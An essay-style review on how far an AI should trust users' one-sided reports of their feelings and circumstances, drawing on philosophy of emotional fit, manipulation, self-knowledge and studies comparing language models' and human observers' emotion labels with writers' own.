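# How far an AI should defer to users' accounts of their feelings and situation

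## What users report and what it means for an emotion to fit

People bring quarrels, worries and bad news to AI chatbots, and many want to know if they are right to feel as they do, even if they don't ask. The AI usually has only the user's message to go on, which is a one-sided account, meaning a description of a situation from only one of the people in it. The AI can defer to a report, accepting it because the user made it and without requiring further support, or discount it, giving it less weight than usual without rejecting it. How much it should defer or discount depends on what the user is reporting, and most messages report several things at once.

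Three invented users describe their feelings and situations to an AI. An anxious employee writes that someone left her off a meeting invitation and that she is terrified of being fired. A depressed man writes that a friend has not replied to him in four days and that nobody cares about him. A woman writes that she is furious with her sister for selling their late mother's ring without telling her.

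Each message has up to four parts. A feeling report is what the user says they feel. A concern is something the user cares about, such as a job, a friendship or their standing. An event report is what the user says happened, limited to what a witness could have observed. An interpretation is what the user takes the events to mean, including other people's motives and what will happen next.

| User | Feeling report | Concern | Event report | Interpretation |
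|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious employee | She is terrified | Her job | Her name is not on the invitation | Her employer is going to fire her |
| Depressed man | None in so many words | The friendship; mattering to people | Four days without a reply | Nobody cares about him |
| Woman with the ring | She is furious | Probably her mother's memory, or fair treatment | Her sister sold the ring and did not tell her | Her sister meant to hide the sale |

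Users mostly leave their concerns unstated. The employee never writes that she cares about her job, but a reader infers it because her fear would make no sense otherwise. Szanto and Tietjen (2025), in *The Appropriateness of Political Emotions*, describe an emotion as evaluating a target in light of a background concern, which they call its focus. The target of the woman's anger is plainly her sister. Its focus could be her mother's memory, fairness between the sisters, or the money, and she has not told the AI which.

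Strictly speaking, the man's message doesn't report a feeling. If he had written "I feel like nobody cares about me", that would still have been an interpretation, because whether other people care about him is a fact about them. The other two messages include some interpretation in their descriptions of events. A witness could confirm that the employee's name is missing, but "left me off" adds that somebody chose to omit her. A witness could also confirm that the sister sold the ring without mentioning it, but "behind my back" adds that she intended to conceal the sale.

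A person's concerns and the facts of their situation together determine the stakes, or what they stand to gain or lose. The stakes of losing a job are different for someone with a year's savings than for someone whose visa depends on the job.

### When an emotion fits

An emotion fits when its object merits it, as fear fits a real danger and admiration fits an admirable person. Much of the current discussion goes back to the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, who warned in 2000 against confusing fit with other ways of approving of an emotion. An emotion also doesn't fit an object merely because the object causes it. According to a review of their later book, *Rational Sentimentalism*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, something is fearsome only if fear of it is correct or merited, whatever fear it produces.

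People confuse whether an emotion fits with whether it is morally appropriate or useful to feel. Yao (2023), in *The good fit*, retells two of D'Arms and Jacobson's examples of the moral confusion. A widowed parent may have a duty to the children not to grieve too heavily, but that does not mean the death is not sad. It may also be wrong to laugh at a sexist joke that is funny. D'Arms and Jacobson use the term "moralistic fallacy" for the inference that an emotion does not fit because it is wrong to feel it. To separate fit from usefulness, Mason, in *Dimensions of Emotional Fit*, imagines a demon who will torture you unless you admire something that is not admirable. Admiring it would be very sensible, but the admiration would still not fit.

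The employee's terror may be ruining her sleep and her work. That gives her a reason to calm down, but it isn't evidence that her job is safe. Yao mentions that people at such moments are told, "Don't be sad, it doesn't help the situation." This can be good advice, but it doesn't show whether the sadness is fitting.

Szanto and Tietjen set out the standard account, which judges whether an emotion fits by its shape and then its size. For the woman with the ring, anger has the right shape only if her sister wronged her. If she did, the right size depends on whether the wrong was bad enough for fury or only for irritation. Some philosophers have since added duration, because anger that fitted on the day she found out may stop fitting once her sister has sincerely apologised.

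An emotion can also be reasonable without fitting. Szanto and Tietjen's example is envy of a neighbour who looks rich but is nearly broke. The envy does not fit, because there is little to envy, but it is warranted by what the envious person could see. The employee would be in the same position if her firm had just announced job cuts and her name was missing only because of a typing error.

An emotion can also fit without being justified. In *The Fittingness of Emotions*, Naar cites a case from Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni in which Bernard is elated to hear from an unreliable informant that his wife is in good health. She is, so his elation fits even though it is unjustified. Similarly, a missing name on an invitation is weak evidence that an employee will be dismissed, but the employer may still be planning to dismiss them. Finding flaws in a user's reasoning therefore cannot show that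 the user's emotion doesn't fit. An AI that has only the user's message can usually judge only whether the emotion would be warranted if the message were accurate and reasonably complete.

Philosophers disagree about what kind of relation fit is. Many who write on emotion think it is accurate representation. On this view, fear presents its object as dangerous and fits if the object is dangerous, much as a belief is true if it matches the world. Naar objects that when people call someone worthy of admiration, they mean that the person's actions count in favour of admiring them, and accuracy doesn't capture this. Evidence counts in favour of holding a belief, but the belief's truth does not do so by itself. On Naar's view, fit is a normative relation, closer to having good reason for a belief than to the belief being true.

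Mason draws on both sides, requiring that an emotion represent its object accurately and that there be reasons of the right kind behind its motivation to act. In one of Mason's cases, a man called Tony is afraid of something mildly dangerous, and his fear correctly represents it as mildly dangerous. But he can attend to nothing else and is desperate to get away, so Mason thinks he is overreacting despite representing the danger accurately. D'Arms answers on behalf of the accuracy view that the feelings, attention and motivation together make up the appraisal. If so, Tony's fear does exaggerate the danger.

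This disagreement matters less often than one might expect when judging a user's emotion, because both camps agree that facts about the object bear on fit, and both can define a fitting emotion as one "merited by its object". It does matter in cases like Tony's. If the employee correctly puts her chance of dismissal at one in twenty but has not slept for three nights, there is nothing to correct on a simple accuracy view, but there is on Mason's. An AI that adopted Mason's view would have to ask how the fear is affecting her week as well as what she believes.

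Yao's own position is harder to dismiss. Yao finds D'Arms and Jacobson persuasive when they argue that an emotion can fit even if it has bad consequences or breaks a duty. But Yao also holds, with Aristotle, that feeling accurately is itself a moral achievement, so nobody can work out what fits from a morally neutral standpoint. Even if Yao is only partly right, anger poses a difficulty. As Szanto and Tietjen point out, anger fits only where there has been an offence, so judging whether it fits already involves a moral judgment. Two people could agree on every fact about the ring and still disagree about whether the sister did anything wrong. In *Affective Engagement*, Pál-Wallin proposes another standard, on which fit depends on what the particular person cares about.

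### Fit as a test of emotional appeals

Almost anything an AI writes to an upset person will stir or calm some emotion. Appeals to emotion only partly deserve their poor reputation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the examples of graphic warnings about smoking and of asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of what they plan to do. Neither seems obviously manipulative, so something must distinguish acceptable appeals to emotion from manipulative ones.

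Noggle (1996) argues in *Manipulative Actions* that beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should be appropriate. To manipulate someone is to try to move them further from those ideals. On this view, an emotional appeal is legitimate when the emotion it evokes fits the situation and manipulative when it does not. In one of Noggle's examples, Mary has to cancel a picnic, and Paul, who dislikes her, tries to make Peter angry with her when only sadness or regret would be appropriate. By contrast, Noggle does not count it as manipulation when someone describes starving children in vivid detail so that a listener will give their suffering its proper weight, even though this method is just as emotional.

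On Noggle's account, fear and anger are appropriate when a person wants something to be the case and believes that it is not, or probably will not be. Joy and hope are appropriate when the person wants it and believes that it is, or probably will be. In both cases the beliefs ought to be true. The want is the user's concern, and the beliefs come from the event report and the interpretation. So an AI that tells the woman she has every right to be furious passes the test only if her sister did something that merits fury.

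The emotion an AI evokes has to fit the user's situation, whether the AI is reassuring or alarming her. Telling the employee she has nothing to worry about evokes relief, which does not fit if her manager is drafting the dismissal letter. Reassurance is therefore not automatically the safe course, though it is sometimes taken to be.

Those who accept some version of the test disagree about whose standard counts. Noggle uses the influencer's own standard, so a person who provokes anger they sincerely think is called for is not manipulating anyone, just as a person who says something false in good faith is not lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that others ask whether the emotion is objectively faulty. If an AI believed a false story about the ring and encouraged the woman's anger, Noggle would have to call this an error, while his opponents could call it manipulation. Under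 either standard, the AI has to judge what happened between the sisters based on one sister's account.

The test has gaps. Nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail all look manipulative, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that they need not produce any faulty state of mind. A fitting emotion can also be put to bad use. In another of Noggle's examples, Jill is anxious because her employer may be about to lay people off. Her partner Jack brings this up while they are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, hoping that her anxiety will make her give way. Her anxiety may fit her situation at work exactly, but it has nothing to do with the holidays. LibreTexts' *Legitimate Appeals to Emotion* likewise identifies the problem as appealing to emotions that are not relevant in the situation. A legitimate appeal therefore needs an emotion that is relevant as well as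 fitting.

### Mill on feelings and circumstances

If judging fit takes knowledge of the user's situation, the user is the obvious person to ask. John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for this in *On Liberty* (1859), as part of his case that society should not overrule adults in matters that concern only themselves. He wrote that ordinary men and women have "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing" anybody else's about their own "feelings and circumstances". Outsiders have to work from general presumptions, which may be wrong, or may be right in general but misapplied by people who see the case "merely from without". An AI reading a stranger's message is in much the same position, since its general knowledge of workplaces and families is a large stock of such presumptions.

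Mill's phrase covers two kinds of knowledge, of one's feelings and of one's "circumstances", and they may deserve different authority. A familiar presumption about feelings, called first-person authority, is that a person's sincere statement about their own present mental state is true and outranks what others say about it. Some philosophers doubt that this holds for emotions. Jäger (2009), in *Affective Ignorance*, quotes Mill's sentence alongside Descartes and Thomas Reid as a claim of special access to one's own emotions, and argues that people often misjudge their own emotions. He does not discuss the "circumstances".

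Users know some parts of their situation better than others. The employee knows far more than any AI about her last appraisal, her savings and how her manager usually treats her. She does not know why her name is missing, though whoever sent the invitation does. The depressed man knows that his friend hasn't replied, but only the friend knows why. Mill's claim is also comparative, so a user may know much more about the situation than the AI does and still be wrong about the crucial part.

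Mill restricted his argument to matters that concern only the person himself, but all three messages are also about someone else. By Mill's reasoning, the sister knows her own feelings and circumstances better than the woman who is furious with her does.

People's access to their own circumstances also counts for less if their state of mind has distorted how they see them. A distortion is a systematic effect of a mood, disorder or grievance on what a person notices, remembers, infers or says. Noggle quotes the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, who held that an emotion limits the information a person considers and the inferences they draw, which is useful when a tornado is coming. The anxious employee may have fixed on the missing name and overlooked the praise she got on Monday. The depressed man may have forgotten that his friend rang last week, and the woman may have left out that her sister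 raised the idea of selling the ring months ago. All three could be sincere, and the AI has no manager, friend or sister to check with. If it defers, it may judge an emotion by an account that the same emotion has shaped. But if it discounts whatever anxious, depressed or angry people say, it will sometimes tell a woman who is about to lose her job that she is imagining the danger.

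## How far people know what they feel

A user's report of a feeling seems the safest part of a message to accept. The anxious employee could easily be wrong about her employer's plans, but it seems odd to suggest that she is wrong about being terrified. Most people would explain this by saying that she is the one who has the feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003, revised November 2026) distinguishes several things this explanation can mean.

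The claim that a person knows her own feelings best may mean any of three things. It may mean that she has a method nobody else has, because she can attend to her fear itself, while others must rely on her face, her behaviour and what she tells them. It may mean that she is more accurate, so that what she says about her feelings is true more often than what others say about them. Or it may describe a social norm, under which answering "I'm terrified" with "no, you're not" breaks the rules of ordinary conversation even if the answer is correct.

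Each of these claims could be true without the others. A pilot who alone can see a gauge has a method the passengers lack, but the gauge may be faulty. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought that people know themselves somewhat better than others do mainly because they are always around to observe their own behaviour, which would make them more accurate without any special method. A norm against contradicting people might exist just to keep the peace. First-person authority can help an AI find out what a user feels only if the claim about accuracy is true. The norm matters when the AI decides how to reply.

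### Infallibility

None of this requires people to be infallible about what they feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kate, whose therapist wrongly tells her that she distrusts her mother. She trusts him and believes it, so she is wrong about her own attitude. A defender of infallibility can set aside beliefs that rest on someone else's word and claim infallibility only for what people find by looking inward. Descartes held a version of this, but only for people who take great care to judge no more than what they are inwardly aware of, which he thought was very hard to do. One objection, which philosophers often trace to Wittgenstein, is that people can be right about something only if they could also be wrong about it.

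Jäger shows that a counterexample to infallibility can also refute self-intimation, the claim that anyone in an emotional state believes that they are in it and anyone not in it believes that they are not. If self-intimation is true, a man who is not angry believes that he is not angry, and if he is minimally consistent, he does not also believe that he is. So no consistent person who isn't angry believes that they are angry, which amounts to infallibility about being angry. One clear case of a consistent person who wrongly believes that they are angry therefore refutes both claims, and the stronger claim that people always know what they feel.

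People also often have no view about whether they are angry, jealous or happy, although self-intimation implies that they always do. Jäger points out that anyone who accepts first-person authority should accept reports of this uncertainty too, since "I can't tell whether I'm angry" is a sincere report about one's own mind. An AI that defers to users' reports of their feelings would then have to accept their uncertainty as well, rather than choose an emotion for them.

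The claim about accuracy holds despite all this. If the employee is right about her feelings nineteen times in twenty and her colleagues are right fourteen times in twenty, she is still the best person to ask, even though she is sometimes wrong.

### How people might know their own emotions

Philosophers who accept that people have some special authority about their own minds disagree about where it comes from, and many developed their theories with beliefs or sensations in mind. *Partial First-Person Authority* (Andreotta, 2023) applies several of these theories to emotions and finds that most fit badly.

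The transparency theory starts from a remark by Gareth Evans. A woman who wants to know whether she believes there will be a third world war thinks about the state of the world rather than looking inward, and she learns what she believes from the conclusion she reaches. Alex Byrne turns this into a rule: if p, believe that you believe that p. Nobody can reason from p without believing p, so anyone who follows the rule ends up with a true belief about their own mind. This holds even though the rule looks like a bad inference, since most facts about the world don't show that anybody believes them.

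Byrne has a similar rule for disgust: if something is disgusting and produces disgust reactions in you, you should believe that you feel disgust at it. To apply the rule to a mouldy loaf, you first have to establish that the loaf is disgusting, which for Byrne means that it appears disgusting. Andreotta replies that if the loaf appears disgusting to you, you are already disgusted by it, so you need to know that you are disgusted before you can use the rule. It is hard to maintain, as Byrne might, that the appearance is a fact about the loaf, because one person can enjoy broccoli and another find it revolting without either being mistaken about the vegetable.

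Reading "disgusting" more objectively, as "meriting disgust", raises another problem. A nervous passenger can judge that flying is safe and still know that she is frightened. She could not learn this from a rule that began "if the flight is dangerous". Such a rule makes knowing what you feel depend on judging what merits the feeling, so it fails whenever someone recognises that their own emotion does not fit. Naomi Kloosterboer also objects that emotions depend on what a person cares about, which looking at the object does not reveal.

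According to Dorit Bar-On's neo-expressivism, when someone cries "I'm so happy!", the words come straight from the happiness, much as a wince comes from pain, with no method or judgment in between. That would explain why listeners presume that such statements are true and find it odd to ask for evidence. The statements can still be mistaken, as when a patient in the dentist's chair exclaims "This hurts!" before the dentist has touched the tooth. On Bar-On's view, the patient has expressed pain without having any, but she hasn't misread the evidence about her state, because she wasn't going by evidence.

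Bar-On's account suits outbursts better than written messages. The employee may have typed "worried", deleted it and typed "terrified", and a word chosen that deliberately is not much like a wince. Andreotta's own objection, supported by examples of varying quality, is that people sometimes misread the evidence about their emotions, which should not happen if Bar-On is right.

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher who thinks people judge their own experience badly, recalls his wife telling him that he was angry about doing the dishes. He examined himself and found no anger, but he concedes that she was right, and that she could read his face better than he could introspect. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist, describes having coffee with a man who hadn't previously interested her. Her face flushed, her stomach fluttered, and she concluded that she was attracted to him. The flu was probably the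 cause, because she threw up when she got home and spent a week in bed with it.

The experiments are less clear than the anecdotes. In 1962 Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer injected people with adrenaline. Those who then spent time around happy people reported euphoria, and those around angry people reported anger. The study has replicated poorly, as Andreotta acknowledges in passing, so it is weak evidence. In 1974 Donald Dutton and Arthur Aron found that men who had just crossed a rickety bridge were more likely to pursue contact with a woman they met there than men who had crossed a sturdy one. They may have mistaken fear for attraction, or the bridge may have made them more attracted to her, in which case they made no mistake. Likewise, Schachter and Singer's participants may really have become angry or euphoric.

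Barrett's own theory makes it debatable whether she mistook the flu for attraction. She holds that the brain makes emotions by giving meaning to bodily sensations in context, so the same stomach ache can be anxiety in a doctor's waiting room and hunger in a restaurant. She finds no pattern in the face, body or brain that all cases of anger share, and so nothing to check a person's label against. She writes that accuracy "has no scientific meaning" here, though one can still ask whether two people agree. On this view, she may really have been attracted to the man for an hour, with the flu causing the sensations. Sincere reports of feelings would then be almost impossible to fault, because the brain determines what an emotion is by constructing it.

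Andreotta objects that people discover emotions they already had. His example is John, who has been uncivil to Max since Max's promotion. Their coworkers can see that John is jealous before it occurs to him. If the jealousy exists only once John constructs it, the coworkers were wrong, and it becomes hard to say what self-deception about an emotion would be. The objection works only if John's behaviour counts as jealousy while he feels none, and Barrett could deny that it does.

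Peter Carruthers credits people with much less self-knowledge. He thinks they read their own minds with the same system they use to read other people's, which evolved for dealing with others. It infers a person's mental state from sensations, behaviour and circumstances. People have more data about themselves than an onlooker does, including their inner speech, but they still have to interpret it. Carruthers applies this to beliefs too, relying partly on experiments in which researchers induced people to write essays arguing for a conclusion and the people then reported believing it.

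Andreotta accepts self-interpretation for emotions but not for beliefs, because beliefs don't come with any particular sensation from which to infer them. This gives people partial first-person authority. The employee knows directly that her heart is racing and that she believes her job is in danger, but she has to infer that she feels terror rather than, say, shame. (This inference is separate from her interpretation of the missing name.) She makes it much as an observer would, but with evidence the observer lacks. In Andreotta's example from Proust, Marcel infers that he loves Albertine from how much he suffers when she leaves. Others might draw the same inference, but they can't feel his suffering.

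As support, Andreotta cites two studies by Lauri Nummenmaa and colleagues. In the first, Finnish, Swedish and Taiwanese participants coloured in a silhouette to show where in the body they felt each emotion. They placed anger mostly in the head, shoulders and stomach, and happiness throughout the body. A follow-up extended this to 100 emotions and other states. Andreotta says the results are what one would expect if people infer their emotions from their sensations. But the same maps would also be expected if people recognised their emotions directly and the sensations merely accompanied them, so the studies can't be used to choose between the two explanations.

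De Vlieger and Giustina, in *Introspection of Emotions*, are more hopeful about introspection. They describe a process that begins with noticing how an emotion feels, before labelling it. In one example, Caroline notices her heart pumping, a smile spreading and an urge to jump, and then classifies these as joy. Andreotta agrees that she does both but would not count the classifying as introspection. That part of the dispute is largely about the word "introspection", since both sides accept that someone could notice the feeling correctly and label it wrongly.

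A report of a feeling therefore deserves less authority the more labelling it contains. "My chest is tight and I feel awful" is about as secure as a report can be. "I'm jealous of my sister" takes more working out. "I'm furious because she sold the ring" adds a claim about causes, and *On Knowing How I Feel About That* (Herzberg, 2019) gives a reason to treat that claim separately. People may be reliable about what an emotion is directed at, but there is no reason to assume they are equally reliable about what caused it. In Herzberg's example, someone is disappointed because they believe it is raining, but the disappointment is about not being able to have a picnic. Similarly, the speaker could be right that she is furious with her sister but wrong that the sale of the ring is the reason.

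Research by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in the 1970s supports the doubt that people know the causes of their responses. People choosing among identical products said they preferred one for its quality, when its position on display had apparently driven the choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wilson later accepted that these studies concern the unconscious sources of people's responses and do not show that people lack access to their current states. The studies are therefore poor grounds for doubting a user who simply says "I'm terrified".

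### Jäger's case for observers

Jäger goes further than any of these authors and holds that observers should often have more authority about a person's emotions than the person does.

Jäger's first example is a story from the philosopher William Lyons about a curriculum meeting. O'Reilly is too caught up in the argument to notice his growing anger at Macdonald, who wants the first-year course to consist only of Existentialist writings. Later Macdonald remarks that there was no need to get so heated, and O'Reilly overhears MacFee wondering why he was so angry. O'Reilly realises that he must have been angry, and Jäger thinks he is quite right to believe them.

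O'Reilly probably is, but he never said during the meeting that he was calm. Jäger has to suppose that O'Reilly would have denied being angry if asked, though the question might instead have made him notice his anger. De Vlieger and Giustina consider a similar case, in which a trained psychologist tells you that you are angry. They argue that if the anger is conscious, the remark only directs your attention, and you still have to check it against what you feel. It might be reasonable to defer to a reliable observer only if the emotion is unconscious. O'Reilly's colleagues could also see his face and hear his voice, and the story is convincing largely because he later agreed with them. If he had thought it over and said that he was excited, a reader would not know whom to believe.

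Jäger also cites Daniel Haybron's remark that the Dalai Lama surely notices things about his emotional state that John Wayne would have missed in his own. People clearly differ in how much they notice about their feelings, and an AI with a single message from a stranger can seldom tell how much that person notices.

As firmer evidence, Jäger cites experiments such as Evans and Johnson's *Stress and open-office noise* (2000), which randomly assigned forty female clerical workers to a control condition or to three hours of the low-level noise typical of an open-plan office. The noise raised the workers' adrenaline but not their noradrenaline or cortisol. Workers exposed to it adjusted their posture and workstations less while working, and afterwards made fewer attempts at unsolvable puzzles. They noticed that the room was noisier but reported no more stress than the control group.

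Jäger infers that the workers had failed to perceive their own arousal. He suggests that they had grown used to it, since less experienced workers in an earlier, shorter experiment did report more stress in noise. He simplifies the results when he says that the physical and behavioural signs of stress went up. Only one of the three hormones rose, and a rise in adrenaline is not itself an emotion. The experiment could also have missed a modest difference in felt stress, because it had only forty people. It shows that the body can react without the person reporting stress, but not that the workers were stressed and didn't know it.

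Alexithymia is a difficulty in identifying one's feelings, telling them apart from bodily sensations and describing them to others. Jäger relies on a 1996 survey of 380 people by Richard Lane and colleagues. They measured alexithymia with a questionnaire that included items such as "I often don't know why I am angry", on which a score of 61 or more out of 100 counts as alexithymic. For a second measure, participants described how they and another person would feel in twenty imagined scenes, such as one in which a close friend wins a prize that both had worked for. Participants also had to recognise emotions in short stories and in photographs of faces and scenes. Those with higher alexithymia scores did worse, even on the parts that required no words.

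This is less direct evidence than Jäger claims that people with alexithymia lack adequate beliefs about their emotions, because the recognition task used characters in stories and strangers in photographs, not the participants' own feelings. The questionnaire also relies on people's own reports that they don't know what they feel, so a high scorer is often right about something important. When a user says "I never know what I'm feeling," that report itself gives an AI good reason to be less sure of the user's other reports about their feelings.

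Jäger's best evidence comes from the studies of repressors. As he describes them, researchers gave people one questionnaire about how prone they were to anxiety and another about how virtuously they behaved, with items such as never hesitating to help someone in trouble. Repressors were those who reported little anxiety and implausibly high virtue. Further work indicated that they believed their answers and weren't just trying to look good. The researchers then exposed them to phrases with sexual or aggressive content, showed them film of industrial accidents or had them play a version of the prisoner's dilemma, and recorded heart rate, blood pressure, skin conductance, facial expression and speech. The repressors reacted as strongly as the comparison groups, and sometimes more so, but reported little or no distress.

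Arousal alone doesn't establish anxiety, since excitement also speeds the heart. Jäger reasonably answers that openly anxious participants showed the same reactions and did call them anxiety, so anyone who calls the repressors' state something else must justify doing so. In a later study by Marion Mendolia, repressors reported more emotion than others did when nothing threatened their self-esteem and much less when something threatened it, which suggests that they aren't simply insensitive. These studies give an AI a reason to doubt some people who say they are fine, but hardly any reason to doubt a user who says that she is terrified.

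### Whether observers do better

Even if all these cases are sound, Jäger has shown only that people err about their emotions. To show that observers should have more authority, he would also have to show that observers err less about the same people at the same moments. The repression studies come closest to showing this, but their observers had electrodes and a comparison group, while an AI usually has a few paragraphs of text.

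Researchers on language and emotion have compared people's labels for their own emotions with observers' labels, though for other purposes. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked which of 27 emotions each post expressed, or marked it neutral. Six human readers and five language models then labelled every post. Three of the human readers shared the author's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed on at least two of these.

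| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Readers different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Precision is the share of an observer's labels that the author had also chosen, recall is the share of the author's labels that the observer found, and F1 combines the two. All the scores are low. The models scored higher than the human readers because they found more of the emotions that authors had marked, but the emotions they named were no more likely to match the author's than those named by a similar human reader. Some posts contained few clues to the author's feelings. One author introduced a pet dove called Toki in a few cheerful words and marked love, excitement and optimism. Other authors marked "neutral" on posts that looked emotional to everyone else.

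*CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models than that study did, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 1,000 first-person accounts of recent emotional events. The writers explained how they saw the events and rated their own emotions. For 500 of the accounts, five outside readers each tried to put themselves in the writer's place. The stronger models equalled or beat these readers on some tasks, but did worse at explaining how the writer had seen the situation and at recognising positive emotions.

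*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, a 2025 study of customer-service conversations, found only weak agreement between customers' own emotion labels and those of outside annotators. The average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. By contrast, *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) reports correlations of 0.9 or higher in many cases between GPT-4o's ratings and those of human participants. Models have evidently learned how people in general respond to emotional material, which is much easier than knowing what one particular writer felt.

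These studies count the writer's own label as the correct answer, so the writer is right by definition and an observer can at best match them. The results therefore can't show whether people know their own feelings better than observers do. If a third of the writers in Li and colleagues' study had been as mistaken as O'Reilly, observers who recognized their actual feelings would have been marked wrong. Li and colleagues suspected that some labels were spurious but kept them, because nobody else can verify whether a label matches what the writer felt. They had also asked which emotions a post expressed, and these may differ from what the writer felt, since a person can post something cheerful while miserable.

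The studies show that an AI is much worse at matching the description the user would give if it has no report of the user's feelings or ignores the one it has.

*LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to read what 9,977 baseball fans wrote about a game and predict how they had rated the experience. Two-thirds of the predictions were within one point of the fan's rating, but on average the predictions were about a point lower. This doesn't necessarily mean that the fans or the model were wrong, because people write about whatever was most vivid or annoying, while a rating covers the whole visit. Similarly, someone who tells an AI about a quarrel is describing the worst part of her week, and an AI that infers her general mood from it will probably guess too low.

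In *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025), three expert coders compared emotion labels from a language model with the ones the writers had given themselves. They preferred the model's label 97 times (43.7%) and the writer's 89 times (40.0%), though one of the three leaned towards the writers' labels. The coders tended to choose the model's labels for being more specific and closer to textbook definitions. Their preferences show that the model's labels were plausible to someone reading the same text, but not that they were true of the writer, who knew things the text left out.

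A fair test of Jäger's claim would need a third measure of what the person felt. Bodily measurements are the obvious candidate, but researchers learned what they mean largely by matching them to what people said they felt. The philosopher Alvin Goldman calls this the problem of calibration. Researchers can detect pain from a brain scan only because earlier patients with similar scans reported pain. The same difficulty affects doubts about introspection. When Schwitzgebel and Russell Hurlburt, a psychologist who defends the method, worked through one volunteer's reports of her experience, they still disagreed at the end about how far to trust such reports.

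Another candidate is the person's own later judgment, and *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) has a suggestive result. It compares speakers' ratings of their own feelings with observers' ratings in two sets of recordings, using a score on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. In the first set, speakers rated themselves straight after speaking. Speakers and observers agreed somewhat on how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling was (0.30) and not at all on how calm or excited the speaker was (-0.04). In the second set, speakers rated themselves after watching the recordings, and agreement was far higher, at 0.78 and 0.56.

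One explanation is that watching the recording corrected them, as his colleagues' remarks corrected O'Reilly. Another is that they began judging from face and voice, as any observer would, and lost touch with what they had felt. The second set also consisted of acted conversations, in which feelings may be easier to recognize. And a person who comes to agree with an observer may have been influenced by the observer's view, since telling people what they feel can change what they report. Later agreement is therefore some evidence that the observer was right at the time, but it isn't conclusive.

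El-Tawil and colleagues also found that agreement depended on how much the subject mattered to the speaker. In the first set of recordings, models' predictions of how pleasant or unpleasant speakers felt hardly matched the speakers' own ratings when the subject had little personal significance. For the most significant material, the best model's agreement with the speakers rose to between 0.7 and 0.8. The exact figures deserve some caution because a language model estimated the significance. Still, people rarely write to an AI about a sister and a dead mother's ring unless it matters to them, and in such cases an AI may judge quite well whether someone feels good or bad, though telling fury from hurt is harder.

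When an AI's reading differs from the user's, part of the difference may come from the AI. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) states its main finding in its title. Human observers have habits too. In CAREBench, they named fewer emotions than the writers did in nearly every category, but "lonely", "panicked", "guilty" and "confused" were relatively more prominent in their answers. The writers may have been lonelier than they realised, or the observers may have imagined how they would feel themselves. The depressed man whose friend hasn't replied never named a feeling. An observer would be inclined to write back "you sound lonely", but that is a guess until he says whether he is.

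## Who decides what matters to a person

Knowing what someone feels doesn't settle whether the feeling fits. Suppose two brothers hear that their father has died. One loved him, and the other grew up elsewhere and met him twice. Grief fits the loss of something loved, so the first brother has reason to grieve and the second may not. An observer who knew only about the death couldn't tell which brother had reason to grieve.

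### Whether fit depends on the person

Pál-Wallin regards emotions as ways of engaging with the world that express what a person cares about and is committed to. He concludes that whether an emotion fits depends partly on facts about the person who has it, a view philosophers call agent-relative. In his example, even fear of a bear that is about to attack fits only if you "still have a lust for life".

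He treats sentimental value the same way, as something that exists only in the relation between a person and an object. A jeweller would offer either sister the same price for their dead mother's ring. But one sister may remember her mother wearing it every day of her childhood, while the other remembers it in a drawer. On this view, losing the ring could merit grief from the first sister and very little from the second, without either being mistaken about the ring.

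On the opposing view, which Pál-Wallin rejects, an emotion is fitting when it accurately represents its object, so the object's value determines whether the emotion fits. This view is most attractive when someone cares too little. If a father feels nothing when his child is in pain, most people would say he is failing to respond to something that merits sorrow. They would count his not caring as part of the failure, and it is hard to see how it could excuse him.

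Defenders of the object-value view can also explain the case of the two brothers. Losses and dangers are always losses and dangers to somebody, so what a person loves can help determine whether a death is a loss to them. Defenders who say this will agree with Pál-Wallin about most cases of grief and fear, but not about anger. Even if the woman didn't care about the ring or about her sister consulting her, her sister might still have wronged her. Her anger would then be fitting on the object-value view, but on the agent-relative account it would have no concern to express.

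So on either view, anyone judging a user's grief or fear usually has to know what the user cares about. But neither view makes the user the judge of whether the emotion fits. What a person cares about is a fact about them, and their report of it can be wrong or incomplete. Agent-relative fit also depends on everything the person cares about, and users seldom mention more than one or two of those things in a message. The employee who writes only about her job may care more about a daughter it keeps her from seeing.

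### Why the facts alone cannot tell people what they feel

The philosopher Richard Moran extends the transparency method from beliefs to emotions, so that people could learn what they feel by considering the reasons for and against feeling it. In *Transparent Emotions?*, Kloosterboer (2015) develops the objection that emotions also depend on what a person cares about.

In her example, a friend has forgotten a date with you, and you want to know whether you are angry with the friend. The fact that your friend forgot doesn't explain why anger would be the right response. Judging that forgetting a date is offensive doesn't settle the question either, because you could judge a stranger's forgetful friend the same way without feeling any anger. You also need to know whether this friendship matters to you, which is another question about your own mind and can't be answered by looking harder at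 what your friend did.

Kloosterboer argues that a defender of Moran can't fix the method by asking whether the forgetting was offensive "for me", because those two words bring back everything the method was supposed to leave out, including the person's plans, fears and relationships. She also rejects asking what you *ought* to care about, even though that looks more like a question about the world. Far more things are worth caring about than any one person cares about, so learning that a friendship is worth caring about doesn't tell you whether you do. This seems right, and it applies to outsiders too. An AI with a complete and accurate record of how the sister sold the ring would still have to ask the user what the ring meant to them.

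Moran describes a patient in psychoanalysis who becomes convinced, from the evidence, that she feels betrayed by someone. Yet when she thinks about what he did, she can't honestly say that he betrayed her. Moran thinks the patient has lost touch with her reasons concerning him. Kloosterboer suggests that she may instead have failed to acknowledge something about herself, such as what he meant to her or what she had expected of him.

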